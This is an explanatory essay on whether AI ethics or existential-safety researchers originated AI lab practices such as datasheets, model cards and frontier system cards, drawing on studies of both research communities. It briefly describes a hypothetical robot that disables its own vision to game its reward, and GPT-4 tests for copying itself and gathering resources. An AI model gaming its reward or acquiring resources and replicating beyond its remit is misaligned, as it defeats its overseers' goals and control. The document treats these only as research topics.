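# AI ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers as sources of AI lab norms

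## Who are the two communities, and how could one tell which of them created a norm?

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping fields that study the harms artificial intelligence can cause. Ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, exclusion and a lack of accountability for mistakes. Existential-safety researchers worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Members of both fields work in universities, non-profit organisations and the companies that build AI. Over the past decade, those companies have begun to publish long documents about their models, review risky projects internally and sometimes delay or restrict a release. Some of these practices began with ethics researchers, some with existential-safety researchers, and some with neither.

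"Existential safety" is a narrower term than "AI safety", which now includes much ordinary engineering, such as keeping a chatbot from giving harmful answers. Much of the evidence about the two fields does not clearly distinguish existential safety from AI safety.

### Two founding concerns

The vocabulary of existential safety comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His examples included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a "badly programmed superintelligence", meaning a machine far cleverer than people, to which its makers have given the wrong goal. In his scenario, the machine is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and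 kills the person who asked. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the moral argument that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such a risk has enormous expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability), because humanity's entire future depends on it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI to a wider public. Miles Brundage, one of the book's academic reviewers (*Taking superintelligence seriously*, 2015), later led policy research at OpenAI.

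Engineers needed research problems they could run experiments on, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) supplied five. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and one at OpenAI; the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrates the five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal covers only the mess (side effects). It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every decision about what to throw away (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

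Amodei and colleagues kept some distance from Bostrom. They thought talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they listed a "Futurist Community" separately from their own. They also wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy, and named fairness and transparency among the problems related to theirs. Yet their social networks overlapped with the futurists'. They thanked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk, in the paper's acknowledgements, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, supported one of them. More important for the history of lab practices, none of the paper's five problems concerns what a company should publish, whom it should consult or when it should hold a model back.

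Ethics researchers started from systems already in use. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field developed from older traditions of studying algorithms in society and grew faster once deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. Its researchers audit systems, interview the people they affect, and report test results separately for different groups instead of as one average, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data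 that carry old inequities into new systems, and ask whose values the objective served.

Existential-safety researchers never built an equivalent of FAccT. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a young field without its own conference that depended on workshops at the big machine-learning conferences, a few specialised labs and the interest of philanthropists. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who observed a close-knit community that relies on online forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and personal reputation. Influence through these channels leaves fewer citations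 than influence through conference proceedings, which makes credit harder to assign.

Both groups had people inside the same companies. Google employed half of the *Concrete Problems* authors and also had an Ethical AI team under Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell helped devise model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, test results and limits. Two of the *Concrete Problems* authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, where they could set company practice themselves.

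### Lab norms and why the credit matters

A lab norm is a practice that AI developers expect of themselves and one another, whether or not a law requires it. A published principle or one company's experiment is not yet a norm. If a developer who skips a practice has to explain why, the practice is probably a norm.

Three kinds of practice matter most for the comparison: documentation, review and release. Documentation covers the written records that accompany datasets and models. These include datasheets, which explain how and why someone made a dataset, and the long system cards that developers now publish with their most capable models. Review takes place inside a company before a project goes ahead. It includes ethics reviews, tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and frontier safety frameworks, in which companies promise particular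 safeguards at particular levels of dangerous ability. Release covers decisions about who gets a model and when, including staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions first or gives a few users access before the rest.

Who started these practices is of more than historical interest because it bears on an argument about how to spend money and careers. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked whether people should work on a distant danger now or wait until it is closer. Early work can easily be misdirected because nobody yet knows what the danger will look like, but it can also steer an effort that is still small enough to redirect. Ord recommended more of this "course setting" over the following decade. Shaping norms inside AI companies is an obvious candidate for such work. If existential-safety researchers joined the labs early and taught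 staff to test for dangerous abilities and to hesitate before a release, then their early work was useful even where its technical results are now outdated.

That argument weakens if somebody else set the norms or would have set them anyway. Suppose companies had an 80% chance of adopting some practice without existential-safety researchers. The researchers who introduced it can then claim credit for the other 20%, plus whatever they did to bring the practice about sooner or in a better form. The same reasoning applies to ethics researchers, whose proposals may have had precursors in other professions.

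Some critics of existential safety accept that it had influence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an attack on the AI safety community from the ethics side, argues that the community's ideas of catastrophic harm shaped the leading developers' safety frameworks. It also objects that companies drew up these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. This is some evidence of influence, since opponents have no reason to flatter the community, but critics who want to blame it for the frameworks have a reason to overstate its reach.

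### Can anyone tell the communities apart?

Dividing credit between two communities makes sense only if they are distinct, and not everyone thinks they are. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats "ethics and safety" as one campaign by one community, and lists the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which works on controlling advanced systems, alongside the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the split a false binary and worry that repeating it feeds an us-versus-them conflict.

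Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing, but the set also included FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those mainly about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding up the keywords from all their papers. Then they mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

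In this network, 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one community, far more than the 50% or so expected if two groups of roughly equal size mixed at random. When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%.

The headline figure of 83.1% is higher than either community's own rate. Among links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and for ethics the rate was 68.2%. The overall rate can exceed both because a link between the communities lowers each community's rate but enters the total only once. The two rates give exactly 83.1%, provided that every link in the count joins people with one of just two labels. The mixed authors, who made up 2,328 (51%) of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, must therefore have been left out of the count or assigned to a side. If they were left out, the 83.1% measures the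 divide only among people who, by definition, had never crossed it.

The 51% figure should also be adjusted downward, because a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list contains words as general as "testing" and "validation". Prolific authors have more chances to use one of these words. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, which suggests that many of the mixed authors write on one subject at a time, or merely share some vocabulary with the other community.

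A second widely repeated finding comes from Roytburg and Miller's abstract, which reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their results table counts authors instead, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary shape of scientific networks, in which a few busy people connect everybody else.

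Their distance results are similarly mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can, so by this measure ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as they are from safety researchers.

The study's scope is a bigger problem for the history of lab norms. Its safety keywords include jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), guardrails and human feedback, so much of the work it counts as safety has nothing to do with extinction. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where existential-safety researchers often publish, and everything before 2020. Several of the practices first appeared in this omitted material. Co-authorship is also a poor proxy for the spread of a practice, because an engineer can copy a template from someone she has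 never met. Roytburg and Miller partly concede this when they list influence through reading and citation among the things they did not measure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two communities by subject matter. They used 1,775 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing peer-reviewed collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. They listed risks and remedies for each field, then labelled every paper against both lists. Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered people who cannot contest an automated decision and data that companies collected without consent, while safety papers covered outsiders who maliciously tamper with an agent's reward signal and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

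Researchers in both communities worried about models that nobody can interpret, results that others cannot reproduce, unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data, misuse and weak governance. They often wanted the same remedy for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted governance mainly to establish who is liable, while safety researchers wanted it mainly to keep systems technically reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also likened the ethics side's datasheets and model cards to the safety side's risk-assessment frameworks and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), as methods for tracing and limiting harm. Lab norms regulate these shared concerns, and each community had its own reasons to ask companies for more disclosure and checking.

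Although the two communities shared a concern, their papers rarely engaged with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far the full text of each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% of papers fell into the category they call disengagement. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 59 papers did what the two researchers call critical bridging, which means addressing the disagreements while building common ground. These scores are uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings of a sample at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements. The study's design also creates part of the divide, since it counts any paper at AIES as ethics, whatever its topic.

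The main division may be between research methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, which draws people from both fields. They sorted respondents into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative groups, because the two usual labels left some people out. The technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines and placed less value on studies of human subjects. The sample probably understates hostility between the fields, since the conference exists to bring them together, but the findings fit the other evidence. A machine-learning engineer who works on fairness may have more in common with one who works on reward hacking than with a sociologist at FAccT.

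The two labels are therefore useful, but only to a limited extent. The communities have separate meeting places and mostly separate literatures, so it makes sense to ask which of them an idea came from. But membership is a poor guide to individuals, especially the well-connected people inside companies who were best placed to change their companies' practices. It is safer to trace a practice through named people and dated documents before considering which community it came from.

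### Five tests of credit

Five tests help to turn such a trail into a judgement about credit.

1. First statement: who first proposed the practice for AI in writing, and did they take it from an older profession?
2. Documented transmission: does a citation, a change of job or a participant's account connect that proposal to what a company later did?
3. Adoption: did developers beyond the first one take the practice up as a matter of routine?
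4. Survival under pressure: did they keep to it once it cost them time, money or political favour?
5. What would have happened otherwise: would employees, governments, customers or the other community have brought in much the same practice at about the same time?

Dates and documents can settle the first test and often the second. The argument for early existential-safety work depends most on the fifth, which requires guessing about a history that nobody observed.

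## Where did the practice of documenting models and datasets come from?

Documentation is the easiest of the three practices to trace, because the people who proposed it published their designs and cited one another. Between March 2018 and January 2019, five groups of researchers proposed that anyone releasing a dataset, a model or an AI service should attach a standard written description of it. At the time, developers often built products on data and models whose weaknesses nobody had written down.

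### How an average can hide a failure

The best-known evidence of the problem came from a test of face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test collections did not suit them, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point medical scale. The products mislabelled these shares of the faces:

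| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. The overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would not have shown a buyer this disparity. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on any existing test, and Microsoft warned only that its service "may not always be 100% precise".

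Buolamwini and Gebru derive their error rates from what they call the positive predictive value, which normally means how often a given label is right. Their numbers are consistent only if the term means the share of each group that the software labelled correctly, which is how most people have read them.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have affected the results. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits and members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. They did not conclude that skin colour was the whole explanation, because the training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or certain ways of presenting as a woman.

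Suppose a hospital tests speech-recognition software on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a local accent and 100 a foreign one. The software misunderstands 9 of the 900 (1%) and 30 of the 100 (30%). That makes 39 mistakes, so the hospital can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96.1%. The developer could raise the figure to 97% by fixing all nine errors among local speakers and doing nothing for anyone else. A disaggregated report would list the 1% and 30% error rates beside the average. Results for small groups would still need some care, because with only 100 foreign-accented patients in the test, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 40%.

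In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already reported that nine gender classifiers did worse on women's faces than on men's, by between 1.8% and 12.5%. Buolamwini and Gebru were new in combining gender with skin type, which exposed a failure much larger than either comparison showed alone.

### Four proposals in 2018

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues made the earliest of the five proposals in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a month after the face study. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component, giving its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. A small flaw in one component can cause trouble elsewhere in the finished machine, and Gebru and colleagues thought that biased data could do the same in an AI product.

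Their datasheet ran three to five pages, with questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned it, how they distribute it, who maintains it, and what legal and ethical issues it raises. Creators would have to state who funded the work, how much the crowdworkers earned, which population the sample represents, and whether the people in it consented. Gebru and colleagues filled in two datasheets themselves, including one for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of celebrity photographs. Where they could not find an answer, they marked the gap in red.

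Ethics researchers also studied how older industries began testing for differences between groups. American regulators made crash-test dummies compulsory in 1973 but did not require a female dummy in frontal tests until 2011. One study of cars made between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47% more likely than men to be seriously injured in similar accidents. In medicine, a 1998 rule required drug companies to report safety and effectiveness by sex, race and age. The datasheet and disaggregated evaluation therefore both had clear precedents outside AI, and ethics researchers can claim credit for introducing them to the field rather than inventing them.

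Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, worried about developers who use text from one population to build language tools for another. Software trained on the English of American newspapers, for instance, may serve speakers of other dialects badly. Bender and Friedman's data statement therefore records details that a general datasheet might miss, such as the variety of a language and the demographics of its speakers. They also thought a data statement could "protect companies from public embarrassment".

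*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), from a group at MIT and Harvard, proposed a label modelled on food packaging to catch bad data before anyone trained a model on it. In the group's anonymous online survey of people who work with data, 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for checking a dataset first. The label had seven parts. People would write some, such as the description of where the data came from, while software could calculate others, such as basic statistics and correlations with census figures. This made a label quicker to produce than a datasheet, but the prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows.

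In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed that suppliers describe the whole AI service a customer buys. A translation service, for example, may combine one model that recognises speech with another that translates it, and a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. The researchers modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written statement that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own testing. A FactSheet would cover a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and history, with results for different ages, regions or genders. Arnold and colleagues used "safety" to include fairness, explainability and robustness when conditions change after training, a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed as distributional shift.

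IBM's FactSheets are the best evidence that companies might have arrived at documentation without the ethics researchers. The argument for them was largely commercial. Customers who cannot judge an AI service will hesitate to buy it, so an honest supplier gains by disclosing more. But IBM borrowed at least part of the design, as Arnold and colleagues wrote that they had drawn inspiration from recent work on datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels.

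So many similar proposals appeared in 2018 that if any one team had done something else, another would probably have put forward much the same practice within months. Gebru and colleagues mentioned in their first draft that the nutrition-label group had already announced a similar idea. The case for crediting ethics researchers as a group is stronger than the case for crediting any one paper, because none of the five papers has an author known mainly for work on existential safety. The nearest thing to a link is an acknowledgment of Yoshua Bengio in the datasheets paper. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only years later.

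### The model card

Gebru and colleagues had written that somebody should design a "datasheet for models", and Gebru soon helped to do so with Margaret Mitchell and seven others. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented in January 2019 at the fairness conference now called FAccT, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. They cited Joy Buolamwini's discovery that commercial systems could not detect her face, and complained that such failures came to light only after a product was in use.

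The card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer reports | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, and what type of model it is | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Purposes and users in mind, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or describing images to blind people; not for judging emotions |
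| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could change the results | Tested by gender and age; skin type, camera and lighting also matter |
| Metrics | Which errors to count, and how sure the model must be before it answers "yes" | Four error rates, at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested it on, and why | The test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs |
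| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The photographs show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type; gender treated as only male or female |

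The choice of metric can favor some people's interests over others'. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators of a camera system want it to miss as few faces as possible, while the people it watches want as few false matches as possible. The researchers advise developers to list every type of error and explain which ones they tried hardest to avoid.

The practice of analyzing results by combinations of groups comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 discrimination case against General Motors. The judges found no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women in its offices were white, and the Black people in its factories were men. Similarly, a model can produce tolerable results for women overall and for Black people overall but terrible results for Black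 women.

The smile detector's four overall error rates were all between 4% and 14%, but breaking the results down by group showed that when it labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. Mitchell and colleagues suggested retraining it with more photographs of older men, and using it where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, as in an app that picks out happy moments.

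Their other case was a classifier that predicts whether readers will find an online comment toxic. Jigsaw, a Google sister company, offered it to websites through Perspective API. The testers swapped different words for groups of people into template sentences, then measured how well the model separated toxic comments from harmless ones for each word. Version 1 did badly on several terms, particularly "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, which its developers had worked to make less biased, performed much more evenly across terms. The case shows why a card must change with each version of a model. It also shows the limits of these early examples, because users had noticed the bias in version 1 before anyone wrote the card, and Jigsaw kept the training data secret.

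The five proposals were meant for different readers. Datasheets and nutrition labels were mostly for people choosing data, and FactSheets were for customers. Mitchell and colleagues also listed "impacted individuals", who might use a model card to understand a system that had affected them and seek a remedy. Their proposal therefore implied a norm broader than good record-keeping, that whoever releases a model owes the people it affects an account of where it fails. Developers can meet this norm only if they first look for the failures, so the disaggregated results are the most important part of the card.

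### What happened when thousands of developers adopted it

Model cards spread through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Mitchell later went to work there, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects her move with the platform's decision to build cards into its model pages. Developers can now fill in a card when they upload a model.

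*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022 had cards. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but its counts work out to 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

Many of the model cards were incomplete. Liang and colleagues searched each card for the usual sections and found that 74.3% described the training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Only 2% of all cards discussed environmental impact, and software had generated most of those passages.

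A bigger problem for the original idea was that the evaluation sections tended to report one result for the whole test set. Using topic analysis, Liang and colleagues could identify results in only 26.9% of these sections, which would be about 4% of all cards. Developers had adopted the card but largely dropped disaggregated evaluation, the part its inventors cared about most.

Lack of time is a poor reason to leave a model card blank. As an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29% over the following weeks, while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. The other batch of 26 showed no benefit, perhaps because the period included Thanksgiving, so the evidence that good cards attract users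 is weak. Testing a model separately on many groups takes much longer than writing a card, which may explain why so few developers report such results.

Two years later, the site had far more cards, but a smaller share of them contained substantive information about risk. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 and found sections about risks or limitations in 64,116. About 85% of these sections (54,448) had no substantive information about risk, in 52,983 cases because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. That left 9,668 cards with such information, about 2% of the total. By the same researchers' counts, the share in the 2022 collection was at least 13%.

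The decline is partly due to growth. The number of cards with real content roughly doubled, but the total rose fourteenfold. Many newer models are slight modifications of older ones, and their makers may have copied the original card or seen no need to repeat it. Hugging Face is also open to students and hobbyists, so blank templates there are weak evidence of how large AI companies behave. They do show that when a platform supplies a form, developers keep the headings but most do not fill in the sections.

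Rao and colleagues' findings also suggest whose concerns reached ordinary developers. They extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the cards and sorted them by type. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44%, and technical failures and limitations another 37%. Malicious use accounted for about 4%, and AI systems pursuing goals of their own for less than 1%. When developers did write about risk, they mostly wrote about bias and errors, which the card's inventors had asked them to document.

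More recent figures for leading models differ. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found a card for all but two of them, and safety-related fields in 75.2%. Words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in the documentation of 256 models, compared with 183 for harmful bias. A keyword can appear in a passing disclaimer, so these counts are weak evidence of the quality of testing. But among the most-downloaded models, concerns more typical of existential-safety researchers had entered a format that ethics researchers designed.

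Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's popularity within this group and the depth of its safety documentation. Who developed the model mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. User demand was evidently not forcing companies to disclose more. By 2026, hardly anybody released a major open model without some kind of card, so publishing one was a norm, but each company still decided what to put in it.

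### Is a card without enforcement a formality?

The empty templates support the objection that a card may only create an appearance of responsibility if nobody checks it and developers face no consequences for leaving it blank or filling it with flattering numbers. A company could even use a vague warning in the card to deflect blame after something goes wrong.

The inventors of these documents anticipated much of this. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent them from misleading readers. They called the card one tool among many and recommended outside audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

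Others came closer to calling for compulsory documentation. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they could pick flattering ones. They wanted FactSheets to begin as a voluntary practice and thought that independent certification might follow where the stakes were highest. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that most American motorists were reluctant to wear seat belts even after carmakers had to fit them, and expected AI to need laws as well as campaigns. The food label that inspired Holland and colleagues had been compulsory since an Act of Congress in 1990. The researchers of 2018 had no power to make documentation compulsory, but governments later wrote it into law.

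Even an unenforced card has some value. A developer who states that a model is unfit for judging emotions gives customers a reason not to use it that way, and gives critics something to quote if the company later sells it for that purpose. Published error rates are claims that outsiders can test. But outsiders must do the testing, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they built their own test and found the failures reported in *Gender Shades*. A blank section in a card would not have revealed those failures. The objection is therefore too harsh on cards that somebody checks, though it is right about cards on their own.

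### Why datasheets spread less than model cards

Datasheets and model cards drew similar academic attention. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each paper, but the only example of practical use it names is Hugging Face's adoption of model cards. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) was still urging organisations to admit no training dataset to their registers without a datasheet, which suggests that not all of them were already doing so.

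Datasheets take more work to complete than model cards, partly because they are longer. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the datasheet at more than fifty questions. The paper completed datasheets for three well-known datasets, concluded that the approach "does not scale" when resources are limited, and devised a shorter format for the rest. A model card requires less information, and much of its technical content is already in the developer's files. Data statements met similar difficulties, and *Data statements from technical concept to community practice*, by McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, describes later work on both the tool and ways of getting people to use it.

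Many of the questions are also hard to answer truthfully. Developers often gather data from the internet without asking permission, and may not know who the people in it are. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018, and also warned that a detailed datasheet could expose an organisation to lawsuits and bad publicity, or reveal information its competitors want. Unlike a resistor manufacturer, which protects itself by documenting its product's limits, an AI company that documents where its data came from may be creating evidence against itself.

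A model card lets the developer avoid most of this danger. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might be unable to describe proprietary training data in full, and in that case asked for basic facts, such as how different groups were represented. This made the card easier to adopt and let companies document a model while saying very little about its training data.

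## How did the model card become the frontier system card, and what was lost or added?

The model card that Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues designed was one or two pages long. The card that Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Developers call the longer document a system card because it describes a model together with the filters, usage rules and monitoring around it. A short chain of citations connects the two formats. Developers added tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and stopped publishing some of the information that ethics researchers had asked for.

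### The chain of documents

OpenAI adopted the model card within a year of its presentation. In November 2019 it published one for GPT-2, an early language model, and credited Mitchell and colleagues in the opening lines. In the card, OpenAI advised against uses that depend on the model's text being true, and asked anyone planning to let the public use the model to study its biases first. OpenAI wrote a similar card in September 2020 for GPT-3, a much larger successor.

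Google and DeepMind, then its sister company, soon began attaching model cards to their papers on language models. DeepMind's papers on Gopher (December 2021) and Chinchilla (March 2022) each included one, and Google's paper on PaLM (April 2022) had both a model card and a datasheet for the training data. These were appendices to long technical papers, which also gave the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

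In February 2022 four Meta employees proposed the "system card". Their example was Instagram, where several models together rank posts, so a separate card for each model would not tell users why they see a particular post. IBM's researchers had made much the same point in 2018 when they designed FactSheets for whole AI services. In April 2022 OpenAI published a document on the risks of its image generator, DALL·E 2. It covered the company's filters, content rules and limits on access as well as the model.

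In the first footnote of its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, OpenAI credits "the concepts of model cards and system cards" as its inspiration. The footnote cites the model card paper by Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's article and OpenAI's own DALL·E 2 document. This is unusually good evidence of influence because OpenAI acknowledged these sources voluntarily. None of the three works was by existential-safety researchers. The format therefore came from the ethics researchers, though partly through engineers at Meta who wanted to explain a product.

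The choice of subjects came from more mixed sources. OpenAI wrote that it had picked areas to test partly from risks that others had already observed, and cited two works. One was *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind survey whose many authors included the ethics researcher Abeba Birhane and Geoffrey Irving, who works on aligning advanced AI with human intentions. The other was a hazard analysis of code-writing models led by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems. At DeepMind, at least, people from both communities were already listing harms together more than a year before GPT-4.

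### Twelve kinds of risk

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in twelve risk areas. The table sorts them by the field that had done most to define each one before 2023. The sorting is approximate, and OpenAI warned that its categories overlap.

| Risk area | Main origin | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Research on language processing | Fewer invented facts than GPT-3.5, but still some |
| Harmful content | Content moderation | An early version helped with self-harm and planning attacks |
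| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Ethics research | Stereotypes, and worse performance in some languages |
| Disinformation | Security studies and political science | Could rival human propagandists, especially with a human editor |
| Weapons proliferation | Arms control, later joined by existential-safety research | Saved hours of research in some cases, but was often vague or wrong |
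| Privacy | Computer security and law | Could help identify people when combined with outside data |
| Cybersecurity | Computer security | Drafted convincing phishing emails, but was poor at exploiting flaws in software |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Existential-safety research | Failed to copy itself and gather resources |
| Interactions with other systems | Safety engineering and economics | Found chemicals that a tester could buy, once the tester gave it suitable tools |
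| Economic impacts | Labour economics | Might displace workers and increase inequality |
| Acceleration | Existential-safety research | The launch might speed up a race between developers |
| Overreliance | Research on how people use machines | People might stop checking a persuasive model |

Only one of the twelve areas clearly came from ethics researchers, and two from existential-safety researchers. The other nine came from older sources or from several. Neither community can claim the card as a whole, although both influenced more than the areas that were clearly theirs. In its discussion of harmful content, for example, OpenAI warned that a biased filter might allow a love story about a heterosexual couple but flag the same story about queer characters.

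The ethics row uses three terms from the AI ethics literature. A harm of representation is a stereotype or a demeaning description. A harm of allocation is an unfair share of something such as jobs or loans. A harm of quality of service occurs when a product works worse for some people than for others, as the face-analysis products in *Gender Shades* did. OpenAI mostly tested for harms of representation. Some versions of GPT-4 hedged when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. An early version wrote jokes about a disabled Muslim man on request, but the released version refused.

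The fear of acceleration, in which one company's launch pushes its rivals to hurry and skimp on safety, comes from the literature on existential risk. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how the way it launched GPT-4 might affect such a race. They expected that delaying the launch a further six months and publicizing it more quietly would slow the race down. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work, but it did not wait another six months to launch.

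OpenAI cited both literatures in a single sentence of the bias section, which warned that AI systems could cement current ideologies and untruths and make them harder to contest later. It cited Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a paper on biased policing data co-written by Kate Crawford, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. The fourth citation was *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues that people should give great weight to the distant future. The ethics researchers had documented how automated systems preserve old injustices, while MacAskill worried about a civilisation stuck with bad values for ever.

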